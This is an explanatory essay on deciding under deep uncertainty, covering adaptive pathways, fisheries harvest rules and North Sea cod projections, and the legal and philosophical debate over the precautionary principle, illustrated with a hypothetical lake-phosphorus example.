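The yearly rule did best however the analysts searched. The ten-year rule beat the schedule only when they designed it for more than one state. A rule that suits a single forecast can set the wrong load, and the town then has to keep that load for ten years. The scores also depend partly on how many policies each search produced, so small differences mean little. Even among flexible policies, those chosen to work in many states still tended to give up performance in any particular one.

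### Deciding in advance when to switch plans

Some responses to a failing lake, such as building a treatment plant, are too large to adjust year by year. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published in 2013, is meant for these. Planners map several sequences of actions and agree beforehand on what would make them move from one action to the next. A signpost is something they monitor, a trigger is the reading at which they start to act, and the switching point is where the current action stops meeting the goal. London's long-term flood defence plan, Thames Estuary 2100, takes a similar approach and includes sea level among its signposts.

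The trigger has to come well before the switching point. The town might start with a limit on fertiliser and keep a treatment plant as the next step. If phosphorus is rising by 0.01 a year, the fertiliser limit stops being enough at a concentration of 0.55, and the plant takes seven years to approve and build, the trigger should be 0.48. But if the rate increases to 0.02 a year just as the town orders the plant, the concentration will be 0.62 when the plant opens, and a lake with a threshold of 0.6 will already have tipped. A trigger of 0.41 would allow for the faster rise, but if the slower rise continued, the town would pay for the plant seven years early.

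Quinn and Reed (2015), in *Improving Multi-Objective Management of Water Quality Tipping Points*, suggested that direct policy search could make the choice of triggers more formal. A computer would test many possible triggers against simulated futures, so planners would not have to choose one by judgement alone.

### Pushing a system to learn about it

Adaptive management treats each decision partly as an experiment. In passive adaptive management, the town chooses the load that looks best on present knowledge and learns from the result. In active adaptive management, the town sometimes chooses a load that looks worse to learn more. *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (Memarzadeh and Boettiger, 2018) gives the example of a fishery manager who suddenly raises the harvest to see how the stock responds.

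Whether such a probe is worth the risk depends largely on whether people can undo the damage. The table again uses the step version of the lake, in which measurements reveal the threshold only when the phosphorus is within about 0.1 of it. The threshold is equally likely to be 0.9 or a lower value. The probe lasts one year, and a cloudy year counts as a loss of 10.

| | Lower threshold of 0.5 | Lower threshold of 0.4 |
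|---|---|---|
| Load without a probe | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Load during the probe | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Chance of tipping if the threshold is the lower one | 6% | 6% |
| Loss if the lake tips | About 20, for two cloudy years | 200, because it never recovers |
| Expected cost of the probe | 0.6 | 6 |
| Expected gain from learning that a load of 0.50 is safe | 3 | 4 |

The town should probe the first lake but not the second, although the chance of tipping is the same for both. Probing the first lake would not be worthwhile if the water took more than about 14 years to clear. The calculation also assumes that one year of measurements is conclusive. If the town needed several years near the threshold, it would face the 6 percent risk again each year.

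### How fisheries turned precaution into arithmetic

A harvest control rule converts the estimated size of a fish stock into a permitted catch. In Europe, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) uses one to advise governments on quotas. Conradt, Funk and colleagues (2024), in *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty*, give two of its reference points for North Sea cod. The first is a fishing mortality of 0.28, which should produce the largest catch the stock can sustain. That rate would remove about 24 percent of the fish in a year if nothing else killed them. The second is a trigger of 97,800 tonnes of adult fish, below which managers reduce fishing.

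A third number, the limit biomass, is the level below which a stock may no longer produce enough young. In this hypothetical example, the limit is 70,000 tonnes. When the stock is below the trigger, fishing mortality falls in proportion to the stock, and all fishing stops below the limit. The table compares this rule with a fixed catch of 24,000 tonnes.

| Adult stock (tonnes) | Share caught under the rule | Catch under the rule (tonnes) | Share caught with a fixed catch |
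|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 24% | 36,600 | 16% |
| 97,800 | 24% | 23,900 | 25% |
| 80,000 | 20% | 16,400 | 30% |
| 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 40% |

A fixed catch gives fishers a steady income, but it takes a larger share of the stock as the stock shrinks. A catch rule that responds to monitoring reduces that share when the stock shrinks, so the fleet has bad years.

The gap between the trigger and the limit allows for errors in the stock estimate. If the typical error is about 20 percent, a stock estimated at 97,800 tonnes has roughly a 5 percent chance of actually being below 70,000. If the typical error is 40 percent, that chance is about 20 percent, and the trigger would have to rise to about 135,000 tonnes to bring it back to 5 percent. Poorer information therefore leads to less fishing, and managers can calculate the reduction before they know the next survey's results.

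The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement brought this approach into international law for fish that migrate long distances or move between national waters and the high seas. It requires states to be more cautious when their information is uncertain. They must also set reference points for each stock and decide beforehand what to do if the stock passes them. Under the agreement, the risk of breaching a limit should be very low, but no number is specified, so managers still have to choose one, such as the 5 percent in the example.

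### Testing a harvest rule on simulated fish

Before adopting a rule, managers can test it with a management strategy evaluation. Analysts simulate the whole cycle, from the true stock to an imperfect survey, a quota, a catch and the next year's stock, under several candidate rules and compare the results. Conradt and colleagues point out that analysts usually weight the simulated scenarios by how plausible experts find them, and that experts often disagree. According to the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, most assessments of fish stocks rest on a single model, so managers do not find out whether a different model would have changed the advice.

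Errors in measuring the stock have caused particular confusion. In 1979 William Reed proved that, under fairly general conditions, managers should leave the same number of fish in the sea whether the stock grows steadily or at random. His proof assumes that managers can count the fish perfectly. Later economists added measurement error and concluded that greater uncertainty called for larger catches, which is hard to reconcile with precaution. Memarzadeh and Boettiger attribute this result to shortcuts in the calculations, some of which did not let errors build up from one year to the next.

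Suppose a manager wants to leave 50,000 tonnes of fish in the sea, and a survey estimates the stock at 66,000 tonnes when it is actually 55,000. The manager permits a catch of 16,000 tonnes, which leaves only 39,000. Many US fisheries allow for such errors by setting quotas somewhat below the calculated maximum. Memarzadeh and Boettiger modeled this practice as a 20 percent cut and tested it on simulated stocks and historical catch data. Neither the cut nor the standard economic rule reliably prevented collapse, even with moderate measurement error. One weakness of the fixed cut is that the fleet keeps fishing however low the stock falls.

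A method from robotics worked better. The manager assigns a probability to every possible stock size, updates these probabilities after each survey, and sets the quota with all future years in mind. A single surprisingly high reading therefore raises the quota only a little. In simulations, this method avoided overfishing and earned more from the fishery, but these assumed that the manager already had the right model of how the fish reproduce.

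That assumption is dangerous if the stock has a tipping point. Boettiger, Mangel and Munch (2014), in *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming*, simulated fish that die out once their numbers fall below a critical level. They gave an imaginary manager 40 years of data, all from when the stock was healthy. Three population models fitted these data about equally well, and in the paper's detailed example, the usual statistical tests did not favour the true one. Two of the three tests chose the simplest model, which has no tipping point. Harvest rules based on models without a tipping point drove the fish to extinction.

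The team's alternative was a Gaussian process, a flexible curve whose margin of error widens away from the data. Because the manager had never seen a small stock, the curve allowed for many possible outcomes at low numbers, and the best policy was to keep the stock from falling that low. This policy performed nearly as well as one based on the true model. The managers in Peterson and colleagues' lake study kept causing collapses because they considered only two models. The Gaussian process avoids that problem without requiring a guess about where the threshold is.

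Montealegre Mora and colleagues trained a machine-learning program to set catches in simulations based on walleye, a North American freshwater fish. The program did no better than the classic solutions when the goal was a large or steady catch, but it beat standard rules when the goals were more complex.

### North Sea cod in 40,000 futures

Conradt and colleagues applied robust decision making to North Sea cod, which yielded up to 550,000 tonnes a year in the 1980s and now yields 40,000 to 50,000. They ran 40,000 projections from 2030 to 2100 under two emissions scenarios and two models of how many young fish join the stock. Warmer water reduces that number in both models, and the team varied the strength of this effect. Each projection used either a fixed catch or a fixed harvest rate (a constant share of the stock). A projection counted as a success if, in every year, the stock was at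 least 97,800 tonnes and fishing mortality was no higher than 0.28.

No fixed catch or harvest rate succeeded in all the projections. Even taking almost no fish succeeded in only about 70 percent of them. Uncertainty about the supply of young fish mattered roughly as much as the amount of fishing, and more than the choice of emissions scenario.

| | Risk of missing the stock or fishing standard | Risk of below-average profit |
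|---|---|---|
| Fixed harvest rate | Rises to 50% at a rate of about 20%, then to nearly 100% at about 25% | Falls to about 50–55% at a rate of 18%, then changes little |
| Fixed catch | Rises steadily to about 80% at 200,000 tonnes | Falls until the catch is about 60,000 tonnes, then rises |

Raising a fixed harvest rate above about 18 percent therefore adds risk to the stock without making the fleet's profits any safer. Raising a fixed catch above about 60,000 tonnes increases the risks to both the stock and profits, probably because more of the simulated stocks collapse and fishing ends.

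The pass criteria partly explain this result. A harvest rate of 25 percent implies a fishing mortality above 0.28, so it fails regardless of stock size. Each projection also began with the stock exactly at the trigger, so one poor year was enough to count as a failure. On the other hand, the team made the generous assumption that the depleted stock would have recovered to that level by 2030.

Conradt and colleagues did not test a rule that cuts fishing as the stock falls. They say such a rule is probably the most resilient option, but they left it out because it might have reduced fishing permanently in some projections and made harvest levels harder to compare. Their results therefore show that no constant level of fishing is safe, but not how much a responsive rule would help. Such a rule could not have helped in the projections that failed even with no fishing.

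A second species can also undermine a harvest rule. In *Navigating Deeply Uncertain Tradeoffs in Harvested Predator-Prey Systems*, Hadjimichael and colleagues (2020) studied a fishery with a predator and its prey. According to *Fisheries Training 0*, Hacklines' copy of a tutorial based on the work, they aimed to balance ecological stability, the size and predictability of the harvest, and profit. They found that small changes in uncertain features of the two populations could move the system into a different regime and make a promising harvest strategy unusable.

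In the simplest predator–prey model, predators replace themselves only if there is enough prey. Suppose they need a prey stock of 45 and a harvest rule keeps it at 50. If the predators turn out to be 20 percent less efficient at converting food into young, they need a stock of about 56 and die out. A manager who monitored only the prey would miss the problem, because the prey stock would still be on target.

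### What has happened to real fish stocks

The broadest evidence is encouraging. In *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), Ray Hilborn and colleagues found that regularly assessed stocks, which supply about half of the world's reported catch, were growing on average. Regions with less developed management had about three times the harvest rate and half the abundance of the assessed stocks. But countries that assess their fish also tend to have better enforcement and more money, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of harvest rules.

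Cod has been much harder to bring back. Brown and Williams (2015), in *Resilience and Resource Management*, list North Atlantic cod among documented regime shifts because stocks that collapsed in the 1990s after overfishing had never recovered. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 and reopened it on a small scale only in 2024, after government scientists lowered the limit biomass. In the North Sea, attempts to rebuild the stock in the early 2000s failed, and Conradt and colleagues suggest that warming may have made it less productive. These cases suggest that cutting the catch works much better before a collapse than after one.

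### When the response comes too late

A harvest rule relies on an estimate that is already out of date. If the latest survey found 97,800 tonnes of cod a year ago and the stock is falling by 20 percent a year, about 78,000 tonnes remain. The rule permits a catch of 23,900 tonnes, which is 31 percent of the remaining fish instead of the intended 20. If ministers keep the same quota for another year, the fleet takes 38 percent of a stock that is already below the limit. Such a delay is realistic, since European fisheries ministers have often set quotas above the level scientists advised. Pollution controls can take even longer, and Bartholomew and Kwakkel note that construction may delay a decision's effect by several years.

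A manager may also monitor the wrong variable. Brown and Williams distinguish the slow and fast variables that drive an ecosystem, and note that identifying them has sometimes taken decades of research. In northern forests, the foliage slowly thickens as the trees mature, until it hides spruce budworms from the birds that eat them. The insects then multiply and kill the trees. A forester who counted only budworms would have little warning. Similarly, a town that measured phosphorus only in its lake would miss the phosphorus building up in the farm soils upstream.

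The step version of the lake gives no warning, so a rule triggered by the sediment's release starts too late. The optimistic policy in the course exercise responded to observations, but it could ruin the lake in its first year, so a low starting load would have helped more than a faster reaction.

### Warnings that lead people to take more risk

Even a timely warning system does not always make a collapse less likely. In *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (2025), Florian Diekert and colleagues model a fishery in which scientists calculate an indicator that rises as the stock approaches an unknown tipping point, and issue a warning if it passes a trigger. According to the University of Augsburg's summary, managers who know about the system start out more cautiously, but if no warning comes, they conclude that a collapse is unlikely and fish harder. The overall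 risk of tipping can end up higher than without the system.

The town's earlier choice between loads of 0.20 and 0.35 shows how this can happen. The higher load gives the better average result only if the chance of the lower threshold, at which that load ruins the lake, is below 1.5 percent. If that chance is 5 percent, a town with no warning system chooses 0.20. With a system that flags 80 percent of fragile lakes and 10 percent of sturdy ones, the chance of the lower threshold drops to about 1.2 percent when no warning comes, and the town raises its load to 0.35. Its overall chance of losing the lake rises from zero to 1 percent, but the town's average result still improves by about 0.03 a year.

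A town that began with a 1 percent chance of the lower threshold would have chosen the higher load even without a warning system. With the same system, it would cut back after a warning, which lowers its risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. A warning system's effect on a lake's safety therefore depends on what the town would have done without one.

Diekert and colleagues find that the trigger giving the greatest economic benefit is generally not the one that reduces the risk most, and that a sensible trigger lies between the two. Their model assumes that fishing directly controls how close the stock comes to tipping. They leave open what happens when other pressures also matter, as warming does for North Sea cod.

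## What the precautionary principle says

If the law binds a town council to a rule for uncertain environmental threats, that rule is probably some form of the precautionary principle. The principle grew out of the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* and now appears in European Union law and several treaties. Its wordings differ greatly. One only bars the use of scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, while another would stop the town from adding phosphorus to its lake until someone had shown that this was harmless.

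### Three wordings

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The 1992 treaties on climate change and biodiversity contain similar wording.

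Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger statement that no longer requires the harm to be serious. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, and calls for an open, democratic process that considers every alternative, including no action. The statement appears in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), an account by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting.

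The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a procedure for officials. They start with a scientific evaluation, and the principle applies if that evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty.

| | Rio Declaration | Wingspread Statement | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that triggers it | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Effects that may breach the level of protection society has chosen |
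| Evidence required | Less than full certainty is enough | Some causes and effects may remain unproven | A scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern |
| Response | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures | Decide whether to act, then keep any measures proportionate and under review |
| Burden of proof | Not stated | On whoever proposes the activity | Case by case |

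Suppose the lake's threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, and ignore the weather. Under the Rio wording, the council may not put off a cheap cut in phosphorus just because nobody knows the threshold, but the wording does not specify how large the cut should be. Under the Wingspread wording, farmers who want to spread more fertiliser have to show that it will do no harm. They cannot show this for any load of 0.14 or more, so the limit would have to be below 0.14.

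Under the Commission's guidelines, the council first decides how much risk is acceptable. The Commission calls this judgement "eminently political", and it largely determines how cautious the result is. With the course exercise's estimate of the threshold, the permitted load is about 0.28 if the council accepts a 1 percent chance of losing the lake, and about 0.36 if it accepts a 5 percent chance. If every threshold in the range is equally likely, accepting a 1 percent chance permits a load of just under 0.15.

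The guidelines let officials respond in many ways, such as funding research, informing the public or deciding to do nothing. The European Commission rejects zero risk as a goal, but accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, though they may give health more weight than money. They should also take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible.

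Small changes in wording can greatly reduce the evidence required before acting. In 1987, ministers from countries around the North Sea accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before there was "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. By 1990, they were promising to act "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link".

### A rule for decisions, procedures or evidence

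These texts also serve different purposes, of which Steel distinguishes three in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. A decision rule selects a policy, such as a particular phosphorus load. A procedural requirement limits how people may decide without selecting a policy, as the Rio wording does when it excludes one reason for delay. An epistemic rule concerns evidence, for example how much proof regulators should demand before they accept a new chemical as safe.

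Guidelines for the international list of threatened species contain a rule of the third kind. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, cites their advice to use a plausible lower bound for population size instead of the best estimate. An assessor who follows this advice will list more species as endangered on the same data.

The Commission separates this kind of caution, the safety margins that scientists build into their assessments, from the precautionary principle, which is for officials to apply afterwards. The distinction matters in practice. If scientists report the lowest plausible threshold for the lake, and the council mistakes it for a best estimate and subtracts its own margin, the town bears the burden of two safety margins for the same uncertainty.

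Steel thinks the principle can do all three jobs. The argument for applying it to evidence is that nobody can decide how much proof is enough without considering how bad each kind of mistake would be. If scientists wrongly declare a lake safe, the town may lose it, while if they wrongly declare it fragile, farmers lose some income. Critics reply that scientists can accept a hypothesis as true without deciding to act on it, so the consequences of acting need not affect the science.

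### The dilemma objection

Many critics argue that the principle is either empty or irrational. In its weak form, the principle is that uncertainty does not justify inaction, which they consider empty because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution. They consider the strong form irrational because it requires precaution against any plausible and serious hazard, and the precaution may itself be such a hazard. For example, the town might treat its lake with a chemical that binds phosphorus in the sediment but could poison the fish. The strong form would then require the treatment because of the phosphorus and forbid it because of the fish.

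Steel finds the usual defences of the strong form inadequate. One is to require a minimum amount of evidence of harm before the principle applies, but the evidence that the remedy is harmful may also meet that minimum. Another, from the philosopher Per Sandin, is to consider only the danger that the precaution addresses. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection is taking a precaution against infection, even if the drugs increase bacterial resistance. Steel replies that anyone setting a general policy on antibiotics has every reason to consider resistance.

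A third defence relies on the common view that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But issuing a regulation is also an act, so this view would count against harmful regulations as well as harmful pollution. Pointing out that the principle can recommend milder measures than a ban is not enough either, since a mild measure can also have side effects serious enough to trigger it.

### Steel's answer

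Steel's own account has three parts. The first, the meta-precautionary principle, is that people who face a serious threat to the environment should not treat uncertainty as grounds for doing nothing. It restricts the rules a regulator may use by excluding those that scientific uncertainty can paralyse, such as a rule that allows precautions only after someone has shown that their benefits exceed their costs. It does not determine whether the regulator should allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water.

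This resembles the weak form of the principle that critics call trivial, but some serious arguments conflict with it. In Pindyck's pollution example, ending emissions at once was worthwhile, but waiting ten years was better because the harm might turn out to be small. Someone who accepts that calculation, wisely or not, is using uncertainty as a reason to postpone a worthwhile measure, so not everyone already accepts the weak principle.

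The second part is a template that each version of the principle fills in by stating what harm and what evidence are enough to justify a particular precaution. One version bans any activity that could cause irreversible harm. Another requires people to replace an activity with a feasible alternative if there is some scientific evidence that the activity will cause such harm.

The third part is proportionality, which Steel divides into two conditions. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the less costly of the precautions that meet the first condition.

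A version of the principle that bans anything that could possibly cause irreversible harm rules out the sediment treatment, because the chemical might conceivably wipe out a fish species. But if studies of neighbouring lakes link phosphorus to permanent collapse, and trials of the chemical found that fish soon recovered, a version that requires scientific evidence of irreversible harm supports the treatment and does not forbid it. If a limit on fertiliser also meets this version's conditions and is cheaper, the town should choose the limit.

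Steel applies the same test to climate change. A version of the precautionary principle that requires action against possible catastrophes supports a carbon tax. Steel argues that it does not also forbid the tax, because the estimated cost, 1 to 3.5 percent of world output by 2050, would not be catastrophic. That seems right for a cost of this size, but the argument depends on how large a loss counts as catastrophic, and a poor country facing a deep recession might set a different threshold.

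Steel's account is less helpful for deciding which version of the principle to adopt. Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, bioethics and normative justification*, points out that consistency is a test for precautions, not for versions of the principle. Munthe compares a version that forbids everything to a rule against needlessly torturing unicorns. Such a version can never justify a precaution, which makes it useless but doesn't show that it is mistaken.

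Many versions can also pass the consistency test. If the town guards against every possible threshold, it must keep the load below 0.14. If it guards only against thresholds that scientists have observed in similar lakes, and the lowest of those is 0.4, it can allow anything below 0.22. Both limits can be consistent, and each can be the cheapest way to meet its standard. Munthe argues that choosing between such standards requires an ethical theory of risk. Steel tries to do without one by relying on past cases in which people acted too late, but Munthe replies that calling those cases errors already assumes that people should have been more careful. This objection doesn't undermine the consistency test, and Munthe thinks the test and an ethical theory could work together.

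### Maximin for a limited set of cases

In 2006, Stephen Gardiner limited the principle to cases in which it seems reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. This core version applies when people have no reliable probabilities, they have little to gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes. Steel lists a further condition, that the precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe.

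The town's earlier choice among three loads does not qualify. The cautious load yielded 2 at every threshold, but the heavy load could yield 20, so caution might mean giving up a great deal. Suppose the possible gains were much smaller:

| Plan | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious load | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Moderate load | −6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Heavy load | −10 | −8 | 3 |

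Gardiner's version now recommends the cautious load, as do minimax regret and expected utility with the earlier probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Steel's main criticism is that the conditions make the decision so easy that rival rules recommend the same choice. A town that starts from such a case therefore learns nothing about which rule to follow when caution becomes expensive.

Thalos rejects the search for a core. Using examples from navigation, Thalos argues in *There is no core to precaution* that precaution consists of many separate practices suited to different stages of dealing with a danger. For a lake, these might include regular sampling, a safety margin and a plan for removing fish if the water turns cloudy. Ranking such practices from weak to strong makes little sense because they do different things. This describes careful management well, but the town also needs to know what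 to do when it can afford only one of them. Steel argues that if the principle is divided into parts with nothing in common, a treaty that calls for precaution doesn't require anything in particular.

In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) calls maximin a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but finds it attractive under four conditions. In two of them, the worst case is either very bad and fairly likely, or unlikely but so bad that it still dominates the average, so ordinary cost–benefit analysis may lead to the same choice. The other two are fat tails, which Sunstein describes as cases where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and uncertainty so deep that nobody can assign probabilities.

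Maximin adds most in the last two cases, but Sunstein has doubts about using it there, because eliminating a danger may be very expensive or may mean giving up a technology with a small or unknown chance of enormous benefits. Gardiner similarly requires that people have little to gain by taking the risk, so he and Sunstein disagree less about when to use maximin than about how often such cases occur.

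### Deciding for people who cannot be asked

A council that sets a phosphorus limit also decides for people not yet born. Buchak (2019) argues in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that this is a reason to give worse outcomes extra weight.

Buchak starts from the idea that two reasonable people can agree on every probability and every value and still make different choices, because one cares more about avoiding bad outcomes and the other about the chance of very good ones. If a policy has one bad and one good outcome, its value in Buchak's theory is

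bad outcome + r(q) × (good outcome − bad outcome)

where q is the probability of the good outcome and r is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) is just q, this is expected utility. If r(q) is smaller than q, the bad outcome gets more weight than its probability.

Buchak gives an invented example with two climate policies. With no limits on emissions, future people have a 5 percent chance of drastic warming, valued at −10,000, and otherwise get 500. With limits, the chance of drastic warming falls to 1 percent, but they otherwise get 0.

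| How future people weigh risk | No limits | Limits on emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, r(q) = q | −25 | −100 |
| Cautious, r(q) = q^2.5 | −764 | −248 |

Expected utility favours setting no limits, but the cautious weighting favours setting them. The cautious person in the table gives the worse half of the outcomes almost five times as much weight as the better half. Buchak tentatively places this degree of caution near the edge of what is reasonable. In this example, limits become the better choice at a much lower level of caution, once the exponent reaches about 1.2.

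Nobody can ask future people how they feel about risk, so Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude unless there is evidence of a different one. For example, a driver who discovers that the rear seat belts are broken should get the passengers' permission before driving them, but does not need permission to repair the belts and arrive late. Buchak admits to not knowing why people can complain about too much risk but not about too much caution.

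Unlike maximin, this rule limits how much a person would give up to reduce a risk. In the example, the cautious person would give up at most about 1,030 in the good outcome, compared with about 420 for someone who maximises expected utility. With the same cautious weighting, the town would prefer a load of 0.20 to one of 0.35 for the lake once the chance of the lower threshold exceeded 0.6 percent, instead of 1.5 percent.

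But the town still needs a probability it can trust, and under deep uncertainty it may not have one. Buchak leaves open what to do when probabilities are imprecise or disputed. A partial answer is that caution may be justified if many models give at least a small chance of disaster.

### Precaution in the choice of models

Sprenger concludes that the precautionary principle does not work as a decision rule, partly because some versions provably contradict basic principles of rational choice. Sprenger instead applies it to the models people base decisions on, so a policy that allows an environmental hazard is precautionary only if models with different structures indicate that the hazard may be negligible.

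In 1991, for example, Nordhaus used an economic model to argue for cutting greenhouse gas emissions very little unless the damage from warming was high, in which case the best cut was about a third. Sprenger argues that even if this had been the best model available, relying on it alone would not have been precautionary. To defend doing little as a precaution, someone would have needed most models to show that cutting emissions cost significantly more than adapting to a warmer climate.

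When there is only one reasonable model, Sprenger looks for a choice that stays best when the model's assumptions change. The example is the info-gap study of the Sumatran rhino, though Sprenger concedes that the info-gap method tests only errors near the first estimate.

Agreement among models is reassuring only if the models do not all leave out the same thing. The managers who kept tipping their lake had two models with the same best phosphorus concentration, so their conclusion was robust across both models, but it was wrong because neither model had a threshold. Sprenger's demand for models with different structures would help if someone had thought to include a model with a tipping point.

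### Legal standing

The principle has its firmest legal basis in the European Union. Article 191 of the EU's treaty bases environmental policy on it, and according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, in practice it also covers food, consumer policy and human, animal and plant health. In a 1998 ruling on the ban on exporting British beef during the mad cow disease crisis, the EU's top court held that institutions may protect people's health before it is fully clear how serious a risk is. Where the institutions have broad discretion, judges step in only if they have made an obvious error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded them, so courts seldom have to decide how much precaution is right.

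Trade law attaches more conditions. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health does not name the principle, but it lets countries restrict imports provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The European Commission explains that a country must base the restriction on the information available, seek more, and review its decision within a reasonable time. Such a restriction keeps an option open while the country learns more.

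On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. The judges named the "precautionary approach or principle" among the principles that guide how states interpret and apply the law. Under customary law, which applies even without a treaty, states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. Precaution helps determine how much care that duty requires, and a state that ignores plausible signs of a risk does not fulfil the duty.

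The judges treated precaution as a guide to other duties and did not list it as a separate duty. The European Commission claimed more for it in 2000, when it called precaution a "full-fledged and general principle of international law". The double name also reflects an old dispute, since the United States has opposed the word "principle" in negotiations because it suggests a rule that courts can enforce.

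The opinion also briefly addresses technologies that reduce climate change but pose further risks. The judges expect states to use "prudence and caution" with them. In *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, Foster reads this as a warning against acting alone, which could apply to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The judges did not explain how a state should compare the risk of using such a technology with the risk of not using it.

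The newest treaty to include the principle covers the high seas, the ocean beyond national waters. It came into force on 17 January 2026 (High Seas Alliance, *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*) and reached 100 parties in September (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026). SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment agency, lists the "precautionary principle or approach" among the Rio principles the treaty covers, so this treaty keeps the double name too. The parties will hold their first conference in New York in January 2027 (Walters, *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas*, 2026).

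## Whether the precautionary principle can be a consistent decision rule

A council that uses the precautionary principle to choose a phosphorus limit or a fishing quota needs the principle to fit with its other beliefs about good decisions. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson (not the Peterson of the lake studies) proved that even very weak precautionary rules conflict with other conditions that most decision theorists accept. The rules do not contradict themselves, so a council can always keep one by giving up one or more of those conditions. Much of the later debate is about what it would have to give up.

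### Peterson's two theorems

Peterson divides outcomes into ordinary ones and "fatal" ones, which we will call catastrophes, and allows the line between the two to be vague. His rules require only that people can compare how likely and how bad the outcomes are, so they need no numerical probabilities.

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, restates the rule behind the first theorem. It has two parts. If one plan is more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, the council should prefer the other. If the two plans are equally likely to cause one, the council should be indifferent between them. Peterson combined this rule with a condition called covariance, which is that a plan gets better if a bad outcome becomes less likely and nothing else changes. Suppose two fishing quotas each carry a 1 percent chance of collapse:

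| | Good harvest | Poor harvest | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quota | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Second quota | 39% | 60% | 1% |

By covariance, the first quota is better. By the precautionary rule, the two are equally good, so the council cannot accept both principles.

Peterson's theorem also assumed dominance and a complete ordering. Dominance means that a plan that does at least as well as another in every state of the world is not worse. A complete ordering means that the council can rank any two plans, and that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Stewart shows that the contradiction follows without either assumption.

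A defender can escape this theorem fairly easily by dropping the second part of the rule, and Stewart acknowledges that some would. The council could then choose the quota with the lower chance of collapse and use the harvests to break ties, which is consistent with covariance. But under the first part of the rule, any difference in the chance of collapse, however small, still determines the choice.

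The second theorem uses a more lenient rule, which requires the council to prefer the safer plan only if the possible catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the other plan is "sufficiently more likely" to cause one. Peterson thought no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject this rule. He also replaced covariance with a condition he called Archimedean. Under this condition, if an ordinary outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better ordinary outcome, some reduction in the chance of a catastrophe can exactly make up for it.

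For example, suppose the council values a good harvest at 10, a poor harvest at 5 and a collapse at −95:

| | Good harvest | Poor harvest | Collapse | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger quota | 60% | 38% | 2% | 6.0 |
| Smaller quota | 40% | 59% | 1% | 6.0 |

The smaller quota's lower risk exactly makes up for its worse harvests, so a council that trades risk against income is indifferent between the two quotas. But if an outcome with a 2 percent probability counts as sufficiently more likely than one with a 1 percent probability, the precautionary rule requires the smaller quota.

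Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, rejects precaution as a decision rule because he considers the other conditions more fundamental. He argues that the principle would prohibit most clinical trials, since nobody can foresee every adverse reaction to a drug before testing it on people. He still accepts precaution as a rule about belief, under which risk assessors should prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, his version also requires assessors to consider all expert views.

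### Boyer-Kassem's objections and the replies

Applying Peterson's conditions requires comparing the possible outcomes. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objects that the principle matters most when nobody can list all the possible outcomes. One example is the damage that chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, did to the ozone layer.

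Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replies that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows and requires only that people could rank the outcomes if they learned more. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, accepts this for likelihoods but not for values, because more information may not make two very different losses comparable.

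Unlisted outcomes are difficult for any precise rule. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) proposes giving some weight to a residual state that covers them all. If that weight is 0.1 and the safe plan would do at least 50 better in the residual state, its weighted advantage there is at least 5. The town should then choose the safe plan unless the risky plan's weighted advantage in the listed states is larger. This rule can justify caution, but it requires the town to put numbers on outcomes nobody has thought of. The rule also weighs harms against gains, which Peterson's precautionary rule does not allow.

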